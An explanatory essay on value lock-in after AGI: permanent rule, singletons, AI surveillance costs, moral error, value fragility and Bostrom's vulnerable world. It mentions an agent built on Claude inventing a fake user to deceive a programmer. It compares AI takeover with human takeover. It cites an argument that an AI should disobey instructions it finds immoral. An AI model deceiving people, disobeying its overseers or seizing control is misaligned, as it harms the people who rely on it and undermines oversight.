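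Some rulers have tried to extend their lives. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reports that Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, received blood transfusions from young Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of dollars of state money on life extension efforts, which reportedly produced a yogurt drink.

A mortal ruler could still leave power to a successor designed to agree with them. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill predicts that most of the beings people create after AGI will be AI systems whose preferences someone has chosen, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then fill the world with sincere supporters and would not need to spy on them.

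The same technology could lock in values in a free society, if each generation made sure that the next one shared its morals. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science progresses because older scientists die and newcomers with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works like this, people could end it by raising descendants who agree with them. Sandberg notes that the evidence for Planck's suggestion is mixed, because some scientific revolutions have won over the older generation. He thinks ageless professors might be a bigger problem than ageless dictators, and proposes term limits, perhaps a century in the same job.

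### Natural disasters

Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one for a million years (10,000 centuries) is only 37 per cent.

Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilisation to be much safer than a human one. Computers do not catch diseases. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight for several years, which kills plants and whatever eats them. AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. Even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the largest to hit the Earth in the last 100 million years, did most of its global damage through the atmosphere. Better technology would probably also make it possible to deflect asteroids.

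If these measures cut the risk tenfold, the chance of lasting a million years would rise to 90 per cent, and a hundredfold cut would raise it to 99 per cent. Such reductions seem achievable, although they depend on protecting industry as well as information. An institution with copies of its software in a thousand places would still be vulnerable if it made all its chips in only two.

Computer viruses could replace biological ones as a threat to a dominant institution. They are unlikely to evolve by accident, because evolution needs copying errors and the institution could correct nearly all of those. But someone could write a virus on purpose, so the institution would have to know what its potential enemies were doing.

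### The cost of watching everyone

The most thorough approach would be to assign every person an AI guard that was at least as clever as a human and watched them constantly. Finnveden and colleagues estimate the cost from the price of computing power. In 2022, renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour. Together they could do between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which is probably at least as many as a human brain does.

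At that price, guarding one person around the clock in 2022 would have cost about $88,000 a year. Guarding all eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy, and there were only enough chips for a few million guards.

The argument relies on falling computing prices and rising wealth. Historically, the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After ten years at the fastest rate, the annual bill would be about $2.3 trillion, close to the world's military spending in 2022. At the slowest rate, the bill would take three decades to fall to about $3.2 trillion. An economy made much richer by AGI could pay sooner. The estimate covers only computing power and assumes that developers know how to build a competent guard using as much computing power as a brain.

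A dominant institution could probably stay in power without controlling most of what people do. Finnveden and colleagues think it would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from settling parts of space outside its control. It might also have to suppress ideas that could corrupt its AI systems. Otherwise people could say what they liked, since the regime would not depend on their support. They could even vote to change its policies, if its values allowed that.

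An AI guard may not understand what a more capable AI system is doing, so the institution might have to ban every AI better than its own. A highly centralised world might also be vulnerable to a hack that a decentralised one would survive. This is the main uncertainty Finnveden and colleagues mention about how much control is enough.

### Millions of years, or trillions

Finnveden and colleagues are less confident that an institution could last for trillions of years than for millions. Lasting that long would require space travel and coping with physical events that nobody can predict. The universe is only about 13 billion years old, and people have studied it scientifically for a few hundred years.

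Finnveden and colleagues consider aliens the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise permanent arrangement. An alien civilisation might already be stronger when the two met, and surveillance at home would not help. Each side could keep its values if attackers could not take occupied territory. Otherwise, the outcome is uncertain. The best models they know of place the first encounter billions of years away. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach, and an institution that controlled its whole cluster by then would never encounter another alien civilisation.

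Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent. Both estimates are again about what is feasible.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler could secure power in stages, without having to arrange a million years of stability in advance. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make it very likely that they can stay for another 20, and use those 20 years to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

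The table gives the chance that such a government survives under two assumptions. In one, the risk of losing power is 5 per cent in every period. In the other, it starts at 5 per cent and halves with each later period. The figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real risks.

| Period | Length in years | Total years in power | Chance of survival at 5% per period | Chance of survival if the risk halves |
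|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 90% | 93% |
| 3 | 40 | 70 | 86% | 91% |
| 5 | 160 | 310 | 77% | 91% |
| 10 | 5,120 | 10,230 | 60% | 90% |
| 17 | 655,360 | 1,310,710 | 42% | 90% |

The government would have to survive only 17 periods to pass a million years. At a steady 5 per cent risk of falling per period, its chance of doing so would be 42 per cent, and its chance of reaching a trillion years would be 15 per cent, though it would still fall eventually. If the risk instead halves after each period, the chance that it never falls is about 90 per cent.

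The result depends on the assumption that the risk per period stays constant or falls while the periods double in length. In the seventeenth period, a 5 per cent risk is spread over 655,360 years, so the government must be about 65,000 times as safe in an average year as it was at the start. If it learned nothing and faced a 5 per cent risk in every decade, its chance of survival would drop below 1 per cent after about 900 years.

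There are some reasons to expect the risk to fall. Finnveden and colleagues point out that many of the expenses of stability, such as a system for enforcing international agreements or vetting important AI systems, are largely fixed. A government that has spent enough to last for decades might therefore be able to last for centuries at little extra expense. It could also learn from experience and decide gradually which values to keep.

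But the risk might stop falling, or rise. In Sandberg's data, the risk eventually rises for dictators, though partly because they age. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that a world government might rot, as firms, legal systems and software often seem to, because it would have no competitors to keep it efficient. A danger outside the government's control, such as an unknown flaw in the design of all its AI systems, would not shrink just because the government had survived so far. It seems unlikely that the yearly risk would halve sixteen times in a row, although AI would give this government tools that no earlier one had.

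MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to start a process that leads to permanent rule, and that it could become irreversible long before anyone has the technology to rule forever. The motive is common, since holding power later helps people protect whatever they value. Liberals and fascists, for example, may each fear that the other will one day take over.

AGI could also make the first steps toward lock-in urgent. Suppose it speeds up political and technological change tenfold. A leader who expects to live another 50 years would then face 500 years' worth of wars and revolutions, and might want a very stable world just to survive to old age.

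### When no power can conquer another

A single ruler is sufficient for value lock-in but may not be necessary. In a defence-dominant world, where holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them, a weak country can survive next to a strong one, and conquest no longer changes who governs what.

Past periods of defence-dominance have ended. Castles protected their owners until cannon improved, and trenches did so until tanks arrived. MacAskill suggests that defence-dominance could become permanent if it still held once every important technology had been invented, and that settling other stars might bring this about. If nobody can conquer a star system already held by others, whoever gets there first can keep it indefinitely. The first allocation of star systems would then matter enormously. "Finders keepers" would favour the groups that were strongest when settlement began,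 and an auction would favour the richest. Settlement might begin soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill says that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to all reachable galaxies beyond it, would probably take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours.

Values could still change within fixed borders. People behind an unbreachable wall could change their minds, hold a revolution or listen to their neighbours' broadcasts. To lock in its values, each power would also have to stabilise itself internally, by the methods that a world government would use. Defence-dominance would mean that no outsider could interrupt this process. The result would be a patchwork of value systems, each permanent in its own territory, which could count as global value lock-in even though no single system prevailed everywhere.

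### Whether competition would set the values instead

A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked what would happen if several undying institutions with conflicting values fought one another. Natural selection might then determine which values survived, and nobody's original plan would matter much. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the general possibility an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

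His main example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more diseases than foragers. But farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers were more numerous and tended to win fights with foragers over territory. After thousands of years, nearly everybody farmed, although most people would probably not have chosen this and no one was in a position to choose.

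Something similar could happen to digital minds that copy and modify themselves. Copies that worked harder would multiply, and traits that did not help them compete would disappear, as legs did in whales. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, the minds would stop being conscious because consciousness was no use to them. Space settlers who wanted only to keep settling might likewise outcompete those who also wanted other things.

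Hanson expects most of our distant descendants to live near subsistence unless strong central controls prevent it. Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game* quotes his calculation that income doubling only once a century would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, but the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Income growth must therefore slow, and groups that had many children would eventually grow faster than income.

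One reply, from the Foresight Institute, is that subsistence need not involve suffering. If the most efficient work needs no minds, there will be nobody to suffer, and if it does need minds, miserable ones have no obvious advantage over happy ones. The first half of this reply is not very comforting. A galaxy full of efficient machinery with no minds would contain no suffering, but most people would think that something had gone badly wrong. Assadi credits Allan Dafoe with the term "value erosion" for the permanent loss of much of humanity's potential through this kind of competition.

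Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If at least one of them is necessary, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

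With probabilities of 60, 70 and 50 per cent, for example, the result is 21 per cent. To get a result below 1 per cent with three equal factors, one would have to think each safeguard nearly 80 per cent likely even if the earlier ones had failed. The formula assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of AI. It gives only a minimum, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. The formula shows how much confidence one needs to dismiss an evolutionary future, though it doesn't establish that such a future is likely.

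People who expect lock-in can reasonably reply that a coalition that already controls nearly everything can forbid competition. Competition might also select less strongly among values than it used to. A human who loves leisure works fewer hours than one who loves money, but an AI system with any long-term goal has a reason to gather resources first, so systems with very different goals might compete equally well. Assadi discusses the related idea that groups with unusual values could compete hard until they were safe and pursue those values afterwards. He points out that this requires both patience and an eventual advantage for defenders, and neither is certain.

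Competition could also produce lock-in. If technology stopped advancing, the practices that won at that level of technology might stay dominant indefinitely. Powerful actors would end up with one of several possible sets of values and keep it if the winners depended on accidents, whereas the future would be fixed without any lock-in event if competition always led to the same result. Hanson's view therefore challenges the idea that somebody will choose the lasting values more strongly than the idea that some values will last.

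### The wash-out objection

MacAskill wrote *Persistent Path-Dependence* to answer a more sweeping objection, that the effects of our actions will eventually disappear unless those actions cause or prevent extinction. People who accept this objection tend to conclude that longtermists should concentrate on survival.

MacAskill replies that past changes in society do not imply that society will keep changing. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always comes to rest in one slot. Societies have kept changing because rulers died, successors disagreed, rivals attacked and inventors disrupted the existing order, and AI could end each of these causes of change.

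MacAskill also thinks the exception for extinction is hard to limit to extinction. Many people who accept the objection also want to prevent AI takeover. But an AI that seized control would probably build a civilisation, so calling the takeover a long-term loss means judging that one lasting civilisation would be worse than another. Anyone who can make that judgement should be willing to ask, for example, whether the far future would be better under American or Chinese dominance. They might answer that human futures all resemble one another more than they resemble an AI's, but MacAskill thinks human futures could still differ enormously in value.

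The argument from consistency seems sound. MacAskill's roulette analogy supports only part of his case, because a gambler who knows that the ball will stop still doesn't know which way to nudge the table. For an action today to matter in the way he wants, it must make a good outcome predictably more likely. This is plausible for some actions, such as preventing one person from taking over the world, but much less so for others, such as choosing between two methods of allocating star systems.

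Finnveden and colleagues argue that a society with some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year will almost certainly enter one eventually. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the probability that it will do so within 5,000 years is over 99 per cent. The yearly chance might not stay fixed, but if it fell permanently to almost nothing, that would itself be a kind of stability.

### How likely lock-in is

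MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. This could mean either a one-in-three chance that events this century settle everything, or near certainty that they settle about a third of what is at stake.

He gives no calculation for his figure of a third of the variance, though he does give reasons to expect big changes. In August 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100, and he thought there was more than a one in three chance that an intelligence explosion would start within ten years. But he assigns no numbers to the several steps between those forecasts and his estimate, so the estimate is best read as a summary of his opinion.

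80,000 Hours reaches a much lower number for a narrower outcome, a totalitarian regime that entrenches itself indefinitely. Its rough calculation for the next century multiplies three guesses:

- a 25 per cent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible
- a 25 per cent chance that some leader or group then tries it
- a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds

Multiplying the three guesses gives about 0.3 per cent. The second guess looks low given MacAskill's observation that rulers throughout history have tried to entrench themselves. Raising it to 75 per cent would bring the product to about 0.9 per cent. The third guess is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. Raising only that guess, to 50 per cent, would bring the product to about 3 per cent. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain about all three guesses.

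Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He has also told Econlib readers (2008) that if his work makes them afraid for their own future, they are taking him too seriously. Given cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, he would lower the probability to 3 per cent if parents were free to use it as they liked, and raise it to 10 per cent if governments regulated it extensively. The number of countries affects his estimate far more. He puts the probability at 0.1 per cent if that number does not fall in the next thousand years, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one.

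## Whether permanent rule by one set of values would be bad

Permanent rule by someone like Stalin would obviously be terrible. It is harder to judge permanent rule by values that most people today would happily live under, such as those of a tolerant and prosperous democracy. Several writers argue that locking in even these values would probably lose most of the value the future could have.

### Moral error

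Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty. In "No Easy Eutopia", one of the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that it was often not obvious, even to the victims, that these practices were wrong. A Roman senator who locked in the best values he knew would have locked in slavery. According to Stein's summary in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, MacAskill's 2022 book draws the lesson that we should not force our judgements on later generations, because they will probably have more insight than we do. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies the argument to AI. A system built in 2026 might ignore the welfare of digital minds, and by 2050, when people recognise that this welfare matters, the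 system might be too entrenched to change.

Many moral views imply that the present is a catastrophe. Opponents of abortion can point to more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and environmentalists to the destruction of ecosystems. These views conflict, but if any one of them is right, something is badly wrong now. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. Women and enslaved people campaigned for their own rights, but chickens can't, and neither would a digital mind designed never to complain.

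We judge the past by our own standards, which makes history seem to lead up to us. The argument doesn't depend on our being right, though, because if two confident societies contradict each other about slavery, at least one of them is wrong. It does depend on a reason to think that later values will be better, and Moorhouse and MacAskill are wary of assuming this. Liberal values may have spread because of historical luck, because they suited post-industrial economies, or because trading partners found it convenient to agree. None of these causes would reliably keep improving people's values after AGI. Some things have also got worse. Factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year.

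Suppose a society has the right answer to 90 per cent of moral questions. If it stays open to change, each century it corrects a fraction *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a fraction *e* of its right ones. In the long run, the share of questions it gets right will approach *c*/(*c* + *e*). This is better than locking in its present answers only if *c* is more than nine times *e*. If it corrects 20 per cent of its wrong answers and abandons 1 per cent of its right ones each century, it will end up about 95 per cent right. If the figures are 10 and 5 per cent, it will decline to about 67 per cent.

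Past mistakes are therefore a good reason to keep values open only if the process that changes values is fairly reliable, and the better our present values are, the more reliable that process has to be. The calculation leaves out the advantage that waiting keeps both options available, since a society can lock in its values later but can't undo it.

### Value fragility

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future shaped by almost the right values could be nearly worthless. He imagines a mind with all our values except our dislike of boredom, which might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether it had really done so. A mind that didn't value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thinks that several such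 omissions, though not all, would each be enough to make the future nearly worthless.

Value fragility is the claim that if two agents' values would still differ slightly after careful reflection, a future strongly optimised for one agent's values would be worth little by the other's. This could be true even if all humans would eventually agree after reflection, because the ideal future of a slightly different mind could still be worth little to all of them.

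The usual explanation is that similar values lead to similar choices in ordinary situations but different ones in extreme situations. Hedonists, who think only pleasant experience matters, would build hospitals, and so would people who think what matters is getting what one wants. With far more advanced technology, the hedonists might fill a galaxy with minds that felt uniform bliss and wanted almost nothing, which the other group would consider a waste.

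Whether value fragility is true depends on what "slightly different" means. Suppose Ann and Ben score every possible future out of 100, and their scores never differ by more than 5 points. By Ben's scores, Ann's favourite future can then be at most 10 points worse than his own favourite, because Ann scores her favourite at least as high as his, and Ben's score for each is within 5 points of hers. For value fragility to be true, their scores must be close for the futures people normally think about and far apart for some extreme ones.

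How the parts of value combine also matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many factors. A future that is perfect in nine respects and scores zero in the tenth is worth nothing if the factors are multiplied, but 90 per cent of the maximum if they are added. Multiplying seems right for consciousness, since most other goods are worth little without it, but wrong for beautiful scenery, which a good world could lack.

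Even if values are fragile in this sense, a ruler with slightly different values would ruin the future only if it optimised very hard and its values left no room for anyone else's. An AI with slightly wrong ideas of helpfulness and honesty might behave much like one with the right ideas, as long as it did nothing extreme. *On the fragility of values* considers an agent that maximises the sum of two sets of values. If one set takes few resources to satisfy, the agent will produce a good world by that set's standards even though it also cares about other things. A commenter there adds that something can be plentiful even if nobody aims at it, as when the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide without trying to maximise it.

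Some values are also compatible with many different futures. For example, people who care mainly about preventing suffering would have little objection to a galaxy of paperclips. Value fragility is a good reason to fear permanent rule by an AI with one all-consuming goal, but a weaker reason to fear a ruler with many moderate aims who wants other people to get some of what they want.

### Wonderful futures that fall short

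Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people do almost anything they like, war has ended, and the Earth is a natural paradise. They argue this world could still lack most of the value possible. Its people might stay in one solar system when a flourishing galaxy would be worth billions of times more. They might treat digital minds as property, or give them so many votes that distinctively human values disappeared. They might also be wrong about what makes a life go well, and never notice. In 2022 MacAskill thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He has since raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent, partly because people with different moral views might trade with each other.

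These percentages rely on a demanding definition. The best future counts as more than twice as good as the common-sense utopia if a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill say a gamble can be better in this sense and still be wrong to take. But somebody who thinks the guaranteed utopia is plainly better has good reason to deny that it falls so far short of the best future.

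### Moral trade

Moral trade is an exchange that people make because it improves the world by their own standards. Annie cares about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. On a larger scale, people with ordinary values might turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, take the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

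A sole ruler has nobody to trade with. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that if only a few people have power, it is less likely that any of them holds the right moral view and can bargain for it.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses an example in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everybody values. Each owner values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations. If they act separately, they all choose simulations, and each gets 1,000 units of value. If they all agree to build civilisations, each gets one unit from every galaxy, or a million units in total. The agreement is worthwhile if there are more than a thousand owners. A dictator who owned all million galaxies would fill them with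 simulations of himself.

Everyone in this example would like to break the agreement while the others keep it, so Forethought prefers a government that shares power widely and can tax people over millions of independent states. The argument is therefore an objection to a single ruler, but not to a single government, since a democratic world republic could raise the tax. The result also depends on people's preferences. If they always spend a fixed share of their wealth on each kind of good, as people roughly do today, coordination won't make them spend more on the shared good. The values people share could also be worthless or cruel.

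Having several powers also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her what she wants. If harms weigh more than benefits, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the value of the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked deeply into this problem. A ruler without rivals would have nobody to threaten, which is a point in favour of a singleton.

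### The character of rulers

People who gain absolute power may be worse than average. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) discusses manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Manipulative and narcissistic people are often obsessed with power, and their traits may help them get it. Hitler had the executions of the 1944 plotters filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, had the film shown over and over.

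A rare trait can be much more common among rulers than in the general population. For illustration, if 1 per cent of people were highly malevolent and each were 20 times as likely as anyone else to seize power, about 17 per cent of those who seized it would be malevolent. Althaus and Baumann concede that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and they name autocrats who governed fairly well, including Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. But Marcus Aurelius left his empire to his son Commodus, who became notorious for his cruelty. Permanent rule would prevent both worse and better successors.

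Absolute power might make a ruler kinder. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), suggests that dictators often hurt people to gain or keep power, and that a completely secure one would have less reason to. Some readers of drafts of "Convergence and Compromise" went further, thinking that a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what is truly valuable and pursuing it. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that somebody can learn what is right and not care. They also offer weak evidence that greater wealth would not make people in general more generous, which may also apply to a dictator who owned the whole world. Today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income.

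Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Developers reward AI systems for being kind, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness, and people are more likely to be sadistic or vengeful. But if an AI took over, its training would have at least partly failed. He also warned that developers would increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. This worry looks more serious now that an agent built on Claude has invented a fake user to deceive a programmer. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average. Part of the disagreement is about whether to be more afraid of an AI with strange values, which might leave a universe empty of anything people care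 about, or a human sadist, who might fill it with suffering.

### Bostrom's case for and against a singleton

Bostrom lists four problems that a singleton could solve and that a world of independent powers might not:

- **Arms races.** These are expensive even without a war, and future weapons could cause extinction.
- **A race to settle space.** Competing settlers might burn up resources that everyone could have used later.
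- **Extreme inequality.** A state or small group with a decisive lead in technology could harm everyone else or take most of the resources. A singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.
- **Harmful evolution.** A singleton could change which traits help people or digital minds to multiply, so that competition did not lead to a terrible future.

His main argument on the other side is that when a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. In a divided world, a state with ruinous policies may fall behind its competitors, and other states may invade or intervene. Its people can emigrate, foreign science and technology can reach it, and more successful societies provide a model for reform. East Germany lost millions of people to the West before it built the Berlin Wall, and many of those who stayed could still watch West German television. People under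 a bad singleton would have no outside society to flee to or learn from.

Bostrom also mentions extra bureaucracy as a drawback, and warns that trying to create a singleton by force could start a war. Trying to prevent a singleton could also be dangerous.

A singleton does worse than a world of separate states because a tyranny with neighbours is more likely to end. Without that difference, the average outcome would be the same. If each of ten equally large states has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny, then on average a tenth of the world's people will live under tyranny. The average is the same for a single world state with a 10 per cent chance. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger of lasting tyranny by preserving a variety of societies within its borders. People could then move between them and learn from them, but only for as long as the central authority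 allowed it.

### If none of the powers shares one's values

Several rulers may be no better than one if value fragility is true and none of them has quite the right values. Ten rulers might divide up the universe and fill their shares with paperclips, staples and drawing pins, which would be no better than a single ruler filling all of it with paperclips. The ten might even agree on a combined goal and act as one ruler.

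Having more powers raises the chance that one of them has the right values, though this helps little if the match has to be exact. A stronger argument is that the powers' values would probably be scattered around the values people have now, which have produced a world that many people consider fairly good. This is reassuring if the powers grow out of today's institutions, but less so if they optimise hard enough for small differences in values to matter. Some powers might also value leaving others alone, so people could pursue goals on their own territory even if no great power shared them.

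The example of the million galaxies suggests the best reply. The owners have different main goals, but they all care a little about happy civilisations, so they agree to build a million galaxies of them. An outsider who also values happy civilisations would be delighted. However, the agreement in that example is only worthwhile with more than a thousand owners, so ten superpowers would still choose ten galaxies' worth of simulations. The argument therefore supports spreading power very widely, but gives little reason to prefer a handful of rulers to one.

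### What might be worth making permanent

Some kinds of lock-in could be good. Finnveden and colleagues mention basic human rights and a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. Such a ban has to work every year, because a single failure could end civilisation.

The moral-error argument applies to these measures too, but with less force. A permanent ban on torture rules out few futures that anyone would later want, whereas a detailed plan for society rules out nearly all of them. The wording could still contain a mistake. For example, a charter of rights written for humans might exclude digital minds forever.

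Keeping the future open may require a permanent rule against lock-in. If every generation is free to lock in its values, one of them probably will eventually. Finnveden and colleagues therefore think some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from ever becoming permanent. The rule would have to stay in force through every generation that wanted to break it, and its enforcers would have to be stronger than any would-be ruler.

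A rule against permanent domination doesn't contradict itself, though it sounds paradoxical. Many countries forbid people to sell themselves into slavery, which takes away one choice to protect all the later ones. Similarly, this rule would exclude only values that require permanent domination, and powerful actors could still adopt nearly any others.

In practice, the enforcers might use their power for something else. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but this clause works only while judges and officials uphold it. Loyal AI could make such a clause last indefinitely, but it would also preserve any mistakes in the clause, and anyone who controlled the AI could add other rules.

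MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a state from which society can guide itself towards the best futures, whatever they turn out to be. In a viatopia, the risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views would flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. He would rather aim for this than for any particular ideal society. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes his earlier advice that if lock-in is going to happen, we should push for "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" values. An earlier Crooked Timber post complained that he paid too little attention to the institutions that prevent empires and keep cultures diverse. This criticism was useful because open-minded values would not last long under a government that could abolish them at will.

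### How the answer depends on ethics

According to moral realism, there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. A society could be permanently mistaken about them, as it could be about physics, unless reflection led its rulers to the truth. *Against Coercion* (2026) sees only a "decent chance" that humans and AI would agree about these facts. It adds that an AI that found its instructions immoral would have a duty to disobey them. An institution built to prevent value drift would treat this AI as faulty and reset it.

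Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a dictatorship would go well just because moral realism is true, since the ruler could avoid or ignore inconvenient truths. Realism therefore makes it especially bad to lock in values before much reflection, but it makes permanent rule more acceptable if the ruler keeps investigating what is right and acts on the results.

Subjectivists think that what is good depends on a person's own preferences, or on the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. Moral error is still possible, because people can be wrong about what they would want after reflection, but there is less reason to expect different people to agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that even two hedonistic utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best, or which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. If values are also fragile, permanent rule by anyone else would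 be close to a total loss.

This seems to imply that everyone should try to become the ruler. Moorhouse and MacAskill respond with a numerical example. Suppose a person has a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course to have a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if that person held all the power. A lifetime of successfully seeking power might increase their share a hundredfold and raise the future's value to a millionth of that maximum. Suppose instead that humans, AI systems and aliens would broadly agree after reflection, and that the future would be worth 10 per cent of the maximum if humanity survives. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then add about as much value, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think a dedicated person could do better than that. They conclude that people should act mainly as if broad agreement is possible. This follows only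 if such agreement isn't much less likely than permanent disagreement.

Permanent rule looks least threatening to people whose values give little weight to ever more resources. If one galaxy would provide 99 per cent of everything they could want, a ruler or trading partner with billions of galaxies could satisfy them by giving up a tiny fraction of its holdings. But many such views limit how good the future can be without limiting how bad it can be. On these views, a small amount of extreme suffering could outweigh everything else, so a ruler's cruelty would matter far more than how the ruler used the other galaxies.

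## What is meant by a fragile world

Permanent rule looks more acceptable if the alternative is a world that destroys itself. People who call the world fragile may mean any of three dangers. Somebody could invent something ruinous. Society's technical systems could become so entangled that one shock makes them all fail. Advanced AI could remove the conditions that present freedoms depend on. These dangers call for different precautions, and some of the precautions against ruinous inventions would threaten freedom.

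### Bostrom's urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

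Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have asked other physicists to stop publishing, but to persuade them he would have had to explain why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but the physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Governments could have tried to confiscate the world's glass, but people could have destroyed its cities long before they finished.

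The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everybody condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when they involve vital national security interests.
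- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom uses "devastation" to mean anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than double the share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

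| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use a devastating capability | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage | Emissions that warm the planet by 15 or 20°C |
| 0 | Everyone expects a technology to do more good than harm, and they are wrong | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" |

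Whether a weapon creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to make and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a virus that killed billions, civilisation probably would not last long. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

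In a Type 2a vulnerability, powerful actors have an incentive to cause devastation even if none of them is mad or malicious. If missile submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, either superpower might have struck first for fear that the other would. Bostrom says a race to build superintelligence could create similar incentives, since the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a rival willing to take more risk.

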